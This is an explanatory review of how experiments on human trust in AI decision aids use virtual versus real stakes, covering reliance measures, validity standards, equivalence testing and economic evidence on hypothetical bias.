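# Virtual outcomes and real consequences in studies of trust in AI decision aids

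## What are virtual outcomes, and why does a study of trust need something at stake?

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a recommendation or a diagnosis and leaves the final decision to that person. Many decision aids now use artificial intelligence (AI), in fields such as medicine, lending and hiring, and researchers run experiments to learn when people trust them, when people follow them and whether people notice their errors. In most of these experiments, a wrong decision has only virtual outcomes, meaning that it has no consequences for the participant outside the task. For example, a score drops, a simulated car crashes, or an invented patient gets the wrong treatment. Nobody has settled how closely people who face virtual outcomes behave like people who could lose something real. This matters because the experiments serve as evidence about hospitals, offices and roads, where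 the losses are real.

In an experiment reported in *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked about 300 people recruited online to imagine working in a university's student support office. Each participant read the records of fifteen second-year students, with their grades, family background and tuition debts, and decided whether each student would graduate or was in danger of dropping out. Students in danger could receive extra support. An AI system offered a prediction for each student, but the researchers had fixed the predictions beforehand so that four of the fifteen were wrong. Everyone who completed the study received £3, regardless of how many students they judged correctly.

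This task, as the researchers ran it, comes close to a hypothetical choice, in which people say what they would do and nothing happens afterwards, even inside the task. The records came from an existing dataset of Portuguese students, so no student gained or lost support, and participants learned only at the end how many answers they had got right. Spillner and colleagues write of "only imagined stakes".

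Small changes would give the same task a virtual outcome. After each wrong answer, the screen could show the student leaving without a degree, or the participant could lose ten points. The decision then has a consequence, but only within the task, and the participant is no worse off afterward. A real outcome lasts beyond the task. The researchers could pay a bonus for each correct answer, or run the study with support officers who were deciding about current students. Points that participants later exchange for money also count as a real outcome.

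A real outcome can be small. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake and earned 12 cents for each correct decision, on top of a base payment of €5.83. Some participants may have cared less about that bonus than they would about a convincing simulated crash. A study can therefore make its outcomes real without making participants care much about them, or the reverse.

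### Why vulnerability belongs to trust

Two definitions have shaped research on trust in machines. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about organisations in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of ...". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something important to the trusting party, whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control them. Lee and See (2004) adapted the idea to technology in *Trust in Automation*, defining trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability".

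Vulnerability means having something to lose if the aid is wrong. In Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust, vulnerability is what the trusting person accepts, while in Lee and See's it is a feature of the situation. Both definitions include it for much the same reason. Lee and See describe trust as a way of coping when people cannot supervise or fully understand the thing they depend on. Trust becomes important to a relationship when people willingly put themselves at risk by handing responsibility for an action to somebody or something else. It plays no part when a person's goals do not depend on what the other does.

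Uncertainty is easy to create in an experiment because participants rarely know whether a given recommendation is correct, but vulnerability is harder to create. Spillner's participants were uncertain about all fifteen students but had nothing to lose by being wrong about any of them.

By one account, a study in which nothing can be lost measures confidence rather than trust. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) explains the difference with a patient whose doctor proposes a treatment. If the illness is mild and serious side effects are unlikely, the patient may accept without considering alternatives, expecting only to be better off, which shows confidence in the doctor's suggestion. If the illness is severe and the treatment might do harm, the patient may look into alternatives and hesitate, and going ahead despite the danger suggests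 trust.

The questionnaires researchers use can also confuse trust with confidence. Spillner and colleagues measured trust with a shortened form of a questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor, who defined trust as the extent to which a user is confident in an aid's recommendations and willing to act on them. Vereschak and colleagues classify this as a definition of confidence because it leaves out vulnerability. The original questionnaire, reproduced in the survey's *Supplementary Materials*, contains statements such as "The system performs reliably", which a participant can sincerely agree with while risking nothing. Another scale, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, is one of the most common in the field and does include an item on whether the system's actions will have a harmful outcome.

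This argument is about what researchers should call the attitude they have recorded. Only experiments can show whether people with something to lose would fill in the questionnaire or treat the advice differently. Participants in a study without stakes may also report an attitude they formed earlier, while using aids whose advice had real consequences for them.

### Trust without reliance, and reliance without trust

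Trust is a state of mind, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on the aid's output. People can rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option. People can also trust a system without relying on it, and Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but do not have enough time to engage it.

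Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, point out that the definition by Mayer and his co-authors separates trust from its outcomes, which are the various ways of taking a risk with the other party. Willingness, though it sounds close to action, is therefore distinct from it. Lee and See still prefer to call trust an attitude. They argue that researchers who treat trust as an intention or an act may confuse its effects with those of workload or self-confidence, which also shape what people do.

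Measurements support distinguishing reported trust from behaviour. In the student support experiment, the trust that participants reported correlated only weakly with how often they agreed with the AI system (r = .25, 95% confidence interval .14 to .35), accounting for about 6% of the variation in agreement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger correlation between a scale of trust and belief and the tendency to follow AI advice (r = .425, or about 18% of the variation). Most of the variation in behaviour was therefore unexplained in both studies. They used different scales and tasks, so the difference between their correlations is not evidence about the effect of stakes.

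Having nothing to lose could be one of those causes. A participant on flat pay, a fixed sum regardless of performance, may accept every recommendation out of trust or to finish quickly, and the click log looks the same either way. Vereschak and colleagues therefore ask researchers to speak of "trust-related behavioral measures" rather than behavioural measures of trust.

### How researchers count reliance

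In a common procedure, the participant gives a first answer, sees the aid's advice, and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately, and 20 of them collected answers in more than one step. About half of Spillner's participants also followed this procedure, and the rest saw the prediction from the start.

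An invented example shows how the measures work. A participant works through the fifteen students with an aid that is right about eleven of them and wrong about four.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases | What the participant did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 7 | Kept an answer the aid confirmed |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 2 | Switched to correct advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 2 | Rejected correct advice |
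| Right | Wrong | Right | 2 | Rejected incorrect advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1 | Switched to incorrect advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 1 | Kept an error the aid confirmed |

Overreliance is following the aid when it is wrong. The aid was wrong four times, and the participant's final answer matched it in two of those cases, so the overreliance rate is 50%. But one of those matches is weak evidence of overreliance, because the participant had already made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

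Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by setting aside all cases in which the first answer and the advice agree. They then calculate two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of them in which the participant changed to the right answer. Here that is 2 of 4, or 50%.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of them in which the participant kept the right answer. Here that is 2 of 3, or 67%.

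Each ratio runs from 0 to 1. A participant who scored 1 on both would have accepted every useful correction and rejected all misleading advice. Someone who accepted all advice would score 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance.

The plain agreement rate leaves out most of this. The invented participant's final answers match the aid's in 11 of 15 cases (73%), but in eight of those the participant had already given the same answer unaided. The switch rate is more informative because it covers only the seven cases where the participant and the aid disagreed at first. The participant switched to the aid's answer in three of them (43%), but this rate still counts good and bad switches together.

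In the hotel review experiment, participants who received advice without an explanation averaged 30% on relative AI reliance and 72% on relative self-reliance. They mostly kept their first answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Researchers have not agreed on a standard set of measures. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance, 10 reported relative AI reliance and 9 reported relative self-reliance.

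Another kind of measure records what people do before they decide, such as checking, which means gathering information to verify the aid's output. Suppose the support office screen showed only the prediction, and the participant had to click to open a student's full record. A participant who opened six of the fifteen records would have a checking rate of 40%. Vereschak and colleagues describe related measures in studies that let participants request a second recommendation or more information. In these studies, researchers take quick acceptance as a sign of high trust.

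That reading depends heavily on what the participant stands to lose. Checking takes time and effort, and it is worthwhile only if an error matters. A participant who receives flat pay and faces no consequences for errors may see no reason to open the record, even if they thoroughly distrust the aid. In *Human Trust in AI* (2026), a survey of experimental economics, Irlenbusch makes the general point that acceptance, delegation and similar behaviours are informative only in relation to the incentives and information that people had.

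Indifference does not explain everything participants do in a task without stakes, though. Spillner and colleagues found that people who gave their own answer before seeing the prediction followed incorrect advice significantly more often than people who saw the prediction immediately. Participants who did not care about the students might have been expected to do the reverse, keeping an answer they had already given and accepting a prediction they saw at once. So at least some participants were weighing the advice even though they had nothing at stake. It is unclear whether they weighed it as a real support officer would, and the researchers suggest repeating the study with stakes that participants feel more directly.

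### What experiments had put at stake by 2021

Vereschak and colleagues' survey has the fullest count of outcomes in this field. They searched the ACM Digital Library, a database of computing research, for experiments on trust in which a participant made the final decision using an AI system's output. They treated robots, virtual agents and automated vehicles as AI. They read 254 papers in full and kept 83, which date from 2005 to early January 2021.

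Only 22 of the 83 papers defined trust. Those 22 used eleven different definitions, three of which mentioned vulnerability. Lee and See's was the most common, appearing in ten papers.

For outcomes, the authors worked from 65 quantitative studies.

| What was at stake | Studies | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcome | 20 | Money (12), waiting time after an error (3), mental effort (2) |
| Virtual outcome | 48 | Harm to the participant within the task, such as a car accident (29); penalties such as lost game points (11); harm to others within the task, such as injury or death (9) |
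| No element of vulnerability | 12 | |

The survey counts 20 studies with real outcomes and 48 with virtual ones out of 65, so at least three must have used both. If the twelve studies without vulnerability are among the 65, which the survey leaves unclear, then fifteen used both. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The types of real outcome add up to 17 and the types of virtual outcome to 49, and elsewhere the survey gives the number of quantitative studies as 66. These discrepancies are too small to change the main finding that close to three quarters of the studies used virtual outcomes and fewer than a third used real ones.

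Even the real outcomes were mostly mild. Of the twelve studies that used money, eight offered only a bonus for good performance, and four combined a bonus with a deduction. A participant who misses a bonus earns less than they could have but leaves with no less money than they came with, so a deduction comes closer to the ordinary sense of having something to lose.

The survey has no separate category for hypothetical choices. A study that describes a patient but never shows what happened to them might count as virtual, because the story contains a possible harm, or as having no vulnerability, because no harm occurs. The 48 studies may therefore include some in which participants saw no consequence. The counts also stop in January 2021, before most of the current research on language models as advisers.

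Some risks can only be simulated in a laboratory, because budgets are limited and no experiment may put a life in danger. Vereschak and colleagues do not ask researchers to abandon virtual outcomes, but they advise them to make sure that a task's outcomes involve vulnerability. Where the outcomes are virtual, they also advise assessing how likely participants are to behave realistically, by finding out how immersive the task is and how engaged participants are. They mention a simulated emergency evacuation that participants rated at 1.5 out of 7 for credibility. Without that rating, a reader of the study might have assumed that the simulated fire had made participants feel at risk.

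Vereschak and colleagues say they are unsure how well such substitutes work. They cite findings from experimental economics that a sufficiently immersive virtual environment may lead people to forget they are in an experiment and decide more realistically, but participants also know that researchers are not allowed to hurt them. They therefore leave it to future research to determine how far virtual outcomes can replace real ones and whether they can make participants feel vulnerable. An experiment could meet one of these requirements without the other. For example, a simulated crash might frighten participants, yet they might still check the aid less often than they would on a real road.

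## What would show that a virtual outcome can replace a real one?

The claim that virtual outcomes can replace real ones comes in three strengths:

1. Virtual stakes change behaviour. People act differently when an error has a virtual outcome than when it has no consequence at all.
2. Virtual stakes change behaviour in the same direction as real stakes. If real losses make people check more, virtual losses do too, though perhaps by a different amount. Researchers call this relative validity.
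3. Virtual stakes produce the same values as real stakes. People check the same share of recommendations, and follow the same share of wrong ones, in both cases. Researchers call this absolute validity.

The terms relative and absolute validity are familiar from research on driving simulators. Blaauw (1982), in *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car*, applied both to driving on a straight road.

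Suppose participants in the support office task, who must click to see a student's record, open 20% of the records when they face no consequences, 35% when they lose points for errors, and 50% when they lose money. Both penalties increase checking, so the effect of the points has relative validity, but it lacks absolute validity because it is 15 percentage points smaller than the effect of the money. Without the group that lost money, the researchers would know only that losing points has some effect. The same limit applies to an experiment in which people check an aid more carefully when an error could drop them from a virtual height, if no group faces a real drop.

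The terms also apply to the effects of things other than stakes. *Beyond Basics*, a paper on driving simulators, gives the example of a study that tests sober and drunk drivers both in a simulator and on the road. The simulator has relative validity if alcohol affects driving similarly in both settings, even if the measurements themselves differ. A researcher could use the same design to test whether a new interface for a decision aid has similar effects under virtual and real stakes.

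### Which standard suits which aim

Suppose a new interface lowers overreliance from 40% to 30% when the stakes are virtual, and from 25% to 18% when they are real. A designer would pick the new interface based on either set of figures. But a university that used the virtual figures to predict how often its staff would follow wrong advice with the new interface would predict 30%, when the actual rate would be 18%.

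Researchers usually make comparisons like the designer's. In *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*, Veldstra, Bosker and colleagues (2015) say that a simulator can be useful without absolute validity, because researchers mostly ask how one thing affects another. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) make a similar case for economics in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, responding to Levitt and List, two economists who had named stakes as one of five ways in which laboratories differ from the outside world. They argue that most experiments look for the direction of an effect, and that the direction carries over unless the new setting reverses it. Levitt and List also thought that the direction of an effect would probably generalise even where its size did not.

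Even a comparison sometimes needs to show the size of an effect as well as its direction. If the new interface slows staff down, a university might accept it for a ten-point fall in overreliance but not for a two-point fall.

| Aim | What must carry over from virtual to real stakes |
|---|---|
| Choose the better of two interfaces | The direction of the difference between them |
| Decide whether an interface's benefit justifies its cost | The size of the difference |
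| Predict how often staff will follow wrong advice | The overreliance rate itself |
| Identify which members of staff overrely | Each person's result |

The last of these aims would require more than matching averages. In *Mixed Reality as an Environment for Reaction Speed Assessment*, average reaction speeds in two kinds of virtual setting differed by only 4.6 milliseconds, but an individual's speeds could differ by more than 100 milliseconds in either direction. A virtual task could likewise measure a department's overreliance rate accurately but misidentify which people overrely on the AI.

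Absolute validity may be out of reach for much research on trust. Hock, Kraus and colleagues, in *How to Design Valid Simulator Studies for Investigating User Experience*, expect it to be hard to achieve when a study measures decisions. They report a common criticism that simulators show what people can do in a dangerous situation but not what they would choose to do, and following or checking an aid is such a choice. Absolute validity may still be achievable for some choices, since *Driving simulator validity*, a survey of validation studies, reports that mid-level simulators generally had it for drivers' choice of route.

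### A simple model of checking

A small calculation can show where virtual and real stakes should lead to different behaviour. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers and a person who weighs costs and benefits correctly. This person checks the aid's advice when

p × w × L > c

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, L is the loss from acting on wrong advice, and c is the time and effort that checking takes. The weight w is how heavily the person feels the loss, which is 1 for a real loss and lower for a virtual loss that the person partly discounts. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, make a related distinction between actual and perceived risk. In their account, people decide whether to depend on an aid by comparing the perceived risk with how trustworthy the aid seems.

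Suppose the advice is wrong one time in ten, acting on wrong advice costs €2, and checking takes effort worth 5 cents. If the loss is real, skipping the check costs 20 cents on average, so the person checks. If the loss is virtual and the person feels it at a fifth of its face value (w = 0.2), skipping the check feels like losing only 4 cents, so the person accepts the advice without checking. The person would check only if w were above 0.25. With an aid that is wrong three times in ten, skipping the check would feel like losing 12 cents even at w = 0.2, and the person would check. Weak virtual stakes may be enough to make people check a poor aid but not a good one.

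In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse a fuller model in which a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how much effort to put into checking its output. They prove that tiny differences in workers' ability to check can abruptly change whether they do the task by hand, delegate it and check the output, or delegate it without checking. An average over many people would usually change more smoothly, because checking takes some people more effort than others.

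The simple model also shows how virtual stakes might distort a comparison of interfaces. Suppose a new interface lowers the cost of checking from 30 cents to 10. With the real €2 loss, people check only if they have the new interface. With the virtual loss at w = 0.2, nobody checks with either interface, so the benefit does not appear in the experiment. Now suppose the new interface lowers the cost from 10 cents to 5, and w = 0.4. With the virtual loss, people check only if they have the new interface, but with the real loss they would check with both. The experiment then shows a benefit that does not exist under real stakes. The better interface does not come out worse in either case, so the direction of the comparison is safe in the way Kessler and Vesterlund describe, but the size of the difference can be badly wrong.

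A difference that appears in one setting but not the other may count as a failure of relative validity. *Correspondence between Simulator and On-Road Drive Performance*, which compares older and younger drivers, sets a strict test in which strong evidence requires each difference to be significant in both settings or in neither.

### When the size of the stakes should not matter

Now suppose the participant has no record to open and must only say whether a student will graduate, and that both possible errors cost the same. The best choice is the answer more likely to be right, whether an error costs €2 or feels like losing 40 cents. Changing the stakes multiplies the expected loss from both answers by the same number, so it cannot change which is smaller.

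This result assumes that the participant's own judgement comes free. It roughly fits experiments in which people give a first answer before they see the advice, since they have already done the work. When people see the advice at once, forming their own view takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a rule for this situation. A person who wants the highest expected payoff accepts the advice when

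P(aid right) ≥ P(person right) − effort cost ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

Suppose a person would be right 80% of the time alone, and an aid is right 70% of the time. The person values the effort of thinking at 5 cents, and the reward and penalty add up to €2. The effort term is 0.05/2 = 0.025, so the person would accept the advice only if the aid were right at least 77.5% of the time, and they decide for themselves. If the stakes feel like 40 cents, the effort term rises to 0.125, the threshold falls to 67.5%, and the person accepts the advice. Weak stakes can therefore produce overreliance even in someone who knows the aid is less accurate than they are.

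Holstein and colleagues cite research consistent with this reasoning, in which performance pay raised the quality of online workers' output only in tasks where extra effort improved the result.

Stakes can also matter without any checking or extra effort if one error is worse than the other. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives the standard formula for such decisions, which is to act when the chance of illness is at least

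cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should treat any patient whose chance of illness is above 10%. If the patient is invented and a miss feels only three times as bad, the threshold rises to 25%. A doctor in the study would then leave a patient with a 15% chance of illness untreated, but would treat a real patient with the same chance in a clinic.

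The advice people should accept also depends on how bad each kind of error is. In a diagnosis case in *The Value of AI Advice* (2024), a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. The expert is then more willing to accept advice that contradicts their own view if it points to disease, and less willing if it points away from it. A study that makes a miss feel less serious could therefore make people look more sceptical of the aid's warnings than they would be at work.

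The threshold moves only if participants discount misses and false alarms by different proportions. If a miss felt like 1.8 and a false alarm like 0.2, the threshold would still be 10%. But participants could plausibly discount them differently, because a false alarm may take them real minutes of extra work, while the person harmed by a miss does not exist. Hock and colleagues mention a similar imbalance in driving studies, where some participants may care more about a high score in Tetris, their secondary task, than about taking back control of a simulated car.

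Under this model, stakes should therefore matter most where people can check the advice or think harder about it, and where some errors are more serious than others and a virtual setting distorts that difference. They should matter least in quick tasks where all errors are equally serious and there is nothing further to look up. If real money makes no difference in an experiment on such a task, that result does not carry over to a clinic where doctors can order another test.

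### What the model leaves out

The model does not account for stress. Vereschak and colleagues note that very high bonuses can put unnecessary pressure on participants and reduce their motivation. Fear of a real accident might similarly make people check advice less well, or accept it just to end the situation, while a mild virtual penalty made them more careful. Real and virtual stakes would then change behaviour in opposite directions, so even relative validity would fail.

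Skill is also missing. Vereschak and colleagues add that payment improves answers less when a task is too complicated, and the model of Huang and colleagues includes the chance that a check will reveal an error. If a check catches only one error in five, checking in the €2 example saves 4 cents on average, even with real money. The figure is the same for a skilled checker who feels the loss at a fifth of its value. A researcher could not tell from the checking rate alone whether participants do not care or do not know what to look for.

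A support officer who misses a struggling student may also be blamed and have to explain the decision to a manager, but an online participant will not. Huang and colleagues treat the worker's own loss from a failure as separate from the institution's, and in their model the worker acts on the worker's own loss. The right comparison for an experiment is therefore the officer's potential loss, which may be much smaller than the student's. Setting w to 1 for every real loss ignores the possibility that some workers feel the consequences of an error only faintly.

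### Why finding no significant difference does not show equivalence

Researchers who compare virtual and real stakes may find no statistically significant difference and conclude that the two are interchangeable. *Beyond Basics* uses the same reasoning to define absolute validity, which a simulator has when measurements in it do not differ statistically from those on the road. But a study that is too small can miss a difference that exists. Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in a social psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

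The median study in Vereschak and colleagues' survey had 48 participants. Suppose a study of that size puts 24 people in each group, and participants check 42% of the advice under virtual stakes and 45% under real stakes. If individual checking rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +15 points. The difference is not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with real stakes raising checking from 42% to 57%.

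To show equivalence, researchers must first decide what difference would be too small to matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, advises them to choose and justify this margin before they see the data. They can then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference below the lower margin and the other to rule out a difference above the upper margin. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researchers can treat the groups as equivalent for their purpose. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margins.

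For example, with a margin of ±6 points and 200 people per group, a difference of 1 point would give a 90% interval of about −2 to +4 points. This interval fits inside the margin, so the researchers could claim equivalence.

Such claims need large samples. A 6-point margin is 0.3 standard deviations in this example. Lakens gives an approximate formula for the number of people per group, which for 80% power (an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the true difference is zero) works out as

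n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 190

This rounds up to 191 per group in Lakens's table, or 382 people in all. A margin of 0.1 standard deviations would require 1,713 per group. If everyone does the task under both kinds of stakes, about 96 people are enough for a margin of 0.3, but that margin is measured in standard deviations of each person's change between the two conditions. People who have just lost real money may also treat points differently.

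Researchers need even more people to show that an interface has the same effect under virtual and real stakes, because they must compare two differences. By the same formula, a margin of 0.3 requires about 380 people in each of four groups.

In *A virtual reality paradigm simulating blood donation serves as a platform* (2024), Williams, Tzelios and colleagues used the two tests to compare a virtual blood donation centre with a real one. They asked 48 people who had never given blood to rate their emotions in the virtual centre, and compared the ratings with averages from first-time donors in a real centre. The margin was half a point on a five-point scale. Calmness was equivalent in the waiting and refreshment areas, but joy was at least 0.7 points lower in the virtual versions of both.

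Stress in the refreshment area averaged 1.50 in the virtual centre and 1.22 in the real one. The difference was statistically significant, but small enough relative to the equivalence test's margin for the ratings to pass. They would have failed with a margin of a quarter of a point. The study compared reported feelings, and people could report the same feelings in both centres but make different decisions.

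Whether a virtual outcome can replace a real one can depend on what is measured. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports the effects of AI advice at two levels of stakes. Advice raised participants' confidence at both levels, by about 46 points at one and 36 at the other, and this difference was significant. Advice also made participants less likely to withhold judgement, by about 16 percentage points at one level and 19 at the other. That difference was not significant, but its 90% interval runs from roughly −9 to +2 points, so the data do not show that the two effects are equivalent within a margin of 5 points.

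A wide margin creates the opposite problem. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), which concerns language models that stand in for human participants, points out that a simulation with no response can pass an equivalence test if the real effect is small. If real losses raised checking by 4 points and the margin were 6, virtual losses with no effect would fall within the margin and pass as equivalent to real ones in a large enough study. Researchers can guard against this by including a group with nothing at stake and setting the margin well below the effect of real losses.

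## Do people choose differently when the money is imaginary?

Economists have long compared people who do a task for real money with people who do the same task for imaginary money, a comparison that research on decision aids mostly lacks. They call the difference in results hypothetical bias, and its size depends heavily on the task. Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 36 such comparisons. Imaginary stakes shifted the typical result on at least one measure in 26 of them (72%), according to *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

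### Risky choices

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, asked people to choose ten times between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, each lottery gave a 10% chance of its higher prize. The chance rose by ten percentage points each time, so in the tenth choice the higher prize was certain. Someone who cared only about average winnings would take the safer lottery four times and then switch. Choosing the safer lottery more than four times indicates some reluctance to take risks. A random draw picked one of the ten choices, and the participant played the lottery they had chosen in it.

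The researchers then multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90. At 90 times, the safer lottery paid $180 or $144 and the riskier one paid $346.50 or $9. The table gives the average number of safe choices.

| Experiment | Prizes | Real money | Imaginary money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Original | 5.2 | Not tested |
| 2002 | × 20 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 2002 | × 50 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 2002 | × 90 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
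| 2005 | Original | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| 2005 | × 20 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

People grew more cautious as cash prizes grew, but with imaginary money they chose much as they had for a few real dollars, however large the prizes. Of the 93 people who faced the 20-fold prizes with both cash and imaginary money, 44 were more cautious with cash, 7 were less cautious and 42 did not change. The averages for the largest prizes are less certain, because only 19 people faced the 50-fold prizes and 18 the 90-fold ones.

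In Holt and Laury's 2002 study, participants who faced both versions made choices for imaginary prizes before real ones. Harrison and colleagues objected that the earlier choices could have affected the later ones. In a 2005 follow-up, Holt and Laury gave each of 168 students only one version. Students were still more cautious when real prizes were larger, but the size of imaginary prizes hardly affected their caution. At the original prize level, real and imaginary money gave almost the same result.

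These figures do not fit the simple model of checking, in which a person discounts every virtual loss by the same proportion. If people valued imaginary prizes at a fifth of their face value, they would treat prizes multiplied by 90 like real prizes multiplied by 18, and would make about six safe choices. The actual average was 5.3. Increasing the imaginary prizes did little to change people's choices.

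These lotteries offered only gains, so they did not make participants vulnerable. Laury and Holt's experiment included losses. Among people who were cautious about gains, more than half took risks to avoid a loss when the money was imaginary. This was much less common with cash, and the most frequent pattern was then caution about both gains and losses.

Some later studies found smaller differences or none. Fitzgerald describes a 2021 experiment by Brañas-Garza and co-authors that used a list of lotteries like Holt and Laury's. Their equivalence tests found no meaningful difference between real and imaginary stakes. A 2022 meta-analysis by Matousek and colleagues found no significant difference between real and imaginary rewards in how heavily people discount those that arrive later. Finding no difference with ordinary laboratory prizes is compatible with Holt and Laury's results, since they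 saw a gap only when the prizes were large.

Larger stakes do not necessarily make people choose more rationally. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, tested the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people contradict the standard economic theory of decisions under risk. The contradictions became more common when the researchers raised the stakes.

### What people say they would pay

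Hypothetical bias is especially large when people state what they would pay for a public good such as environmental protection. One meta-analysis that Fitzgerald cites found that people overstate the amount by 35%, and another found 200%. At those rates, someone who would really pay €10 would say €13.50 or €30. The bias is common but not always clear in a single study. Of the 35 willingness-to-pay studies that Harrison and Rutström reviewed, only two reported no bias, and 16 reported a statistically significant one.

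The difference also appears with ordinary goods. In an experiment by Fang and colleagues (2021), participants chose between two strawberry yogurts and buying nothing. Fitzgerald's re-analysis found that they were 18 percentage points more likely to buy when they would not have to pay. Some participants chose in a virtual reality supermarket, but this did not clearly change the difference.

### Effort and judgement

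Camerer and Hogarth found that real money had more consistent effects on judgement, learning, memory and effort than on choices that reveal preferences. In *Real incentives really matter*, Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis (2026) measured effort on a decoding task. Some participants heard nothing about payment for performance, some worked for an imaginary rate per item, and others worked for a real one. Imaginary pay produced modestly more effort than no mention of pay, but much less than real pay, even when the researchers greatly inflated the imaginary amounts.

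This design has the three groups needed to judge whether virtual stakes can replace real ones. Imaginary pay changed effort in the same direction as real pay, but not by the same amount.

In a larger experiment, Janas, Lozano and colleagues (2025, *Bringing It All Back Home*) gave 3,000 American adults several tasks, including nine puzzles from a standard test of abstract reasoning. Participants who could earn $2 per correct answer solved 4.9 puzzles on average, compared with 4.4 for those who heard nothing about payment, and spent 13% longer on them. Across three tasks, participants who could earn real money also spent between 32% and 49% more time per word on the instructions.

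Payment also changed comparisons between groups. Without payment, people with above-median incomes outscored the rest on the puzzles by 0.39 standard deviations, but with it the gap was only 0.11. The unpaid scores may therefore have partly measured how willing people were to try. In six of the twelve group comparisons Janas and colleagues made, the difference was significant in only one payment condition. That criterion is loose, because a gap can cross the significance threshold while hardly changing. The change in the gap was itself significant at the 5% level in three of the twelve comparisons.

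Extra effort does not always produce better answers. Enke and colleagues (2023) gave students in Nairobi reasoning problems that often mislead people, first without payment and then for either an ordinary or a very high bonus. The very high bonus made students take about 40% longer, but their accuracy improved only slightly or not at all.

### Giving and trusting

In a trust game, one player can send money to another, the researchers multiply the amount, and the second player decides how much to send back. The sender is vulnerable because the receiver may keep everything.

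Few studies have compared trust games played for real money with trust games played for imaginary money. Amir and colleagues (2012) had 756 people each play one of four games online, including a trust game, for either small real sums or no real money. Each version of each game had about 95 players. Even if real and imaginary money had the same effect, groups of that size would have only about a one-in-three chance of showing that the average results for the two versions were within 0.3 standard deviations of each other.

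Researchers know more about the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. It resembles the receiver's decision in a trust game. In *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) ran the game online, paying everyone, one person in ten or nobody. When 1,195 people each divided £1, they gave away about 42% on average under all three arrangements. When a new group of 308 people divided £5, those certain to be paid gave 31%, those with a one-in-ten chance of payment gave 42%, and those dividing imaginary money gave 41%.

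If receivers in a trust game respond as players in the dictator game do, they will return less when the sum is real and large enough to matter. A sender who expects this has reason to trust them less. But the sender's choice also depends on their beliefs about the receiver and their attitude to risk, so we cannot tell from the dictator game how much trust would fall.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that unpaid participants may not fully believe the money is imaginary. The researchers gave 299 people instructions for a dictator game with an imaginary £5 and asked how likely it was that anyone would receive real money.

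| Wording of the instructions | Average estimated chance of real payment | Share who expected no real payment |
|---|---|---|
| "Imagine" dividing the money | 40% | 10% |
| Payments are "hypothetical" | 30% | Under 30% |
| The money is "not real" | 10% | 70% |

Inattention is unlikely to explain this, because 295 of the 299 passed an attention check. Some of the unpaid groups in this literature may therefore have thought they had a chance of receiving real money, which would make hypothetical bias look smaller than it is. A study of virtual stakes can avoid this problem by asking participants what they expect to receive.

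### Payments that are too small or too large

Paying people a little can make them perform worse than paying them nothing. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) compared scores on an IQ test under different payment schemes. According to Janas and colleagues' summary, high pay per correct answer improved performance, but low pay could reduce it. A common explanation, which psychologists call crowding out, is that people who were working out of interest or pride come to see the task as badly paid work.

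Very large payments can also hurt performance. Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, warns that high stakes may make people "choke under pressure". Ariely and colleagues (2009) reported that in rural India, people offered the largest prizes for playing games performed worse than people offered less.

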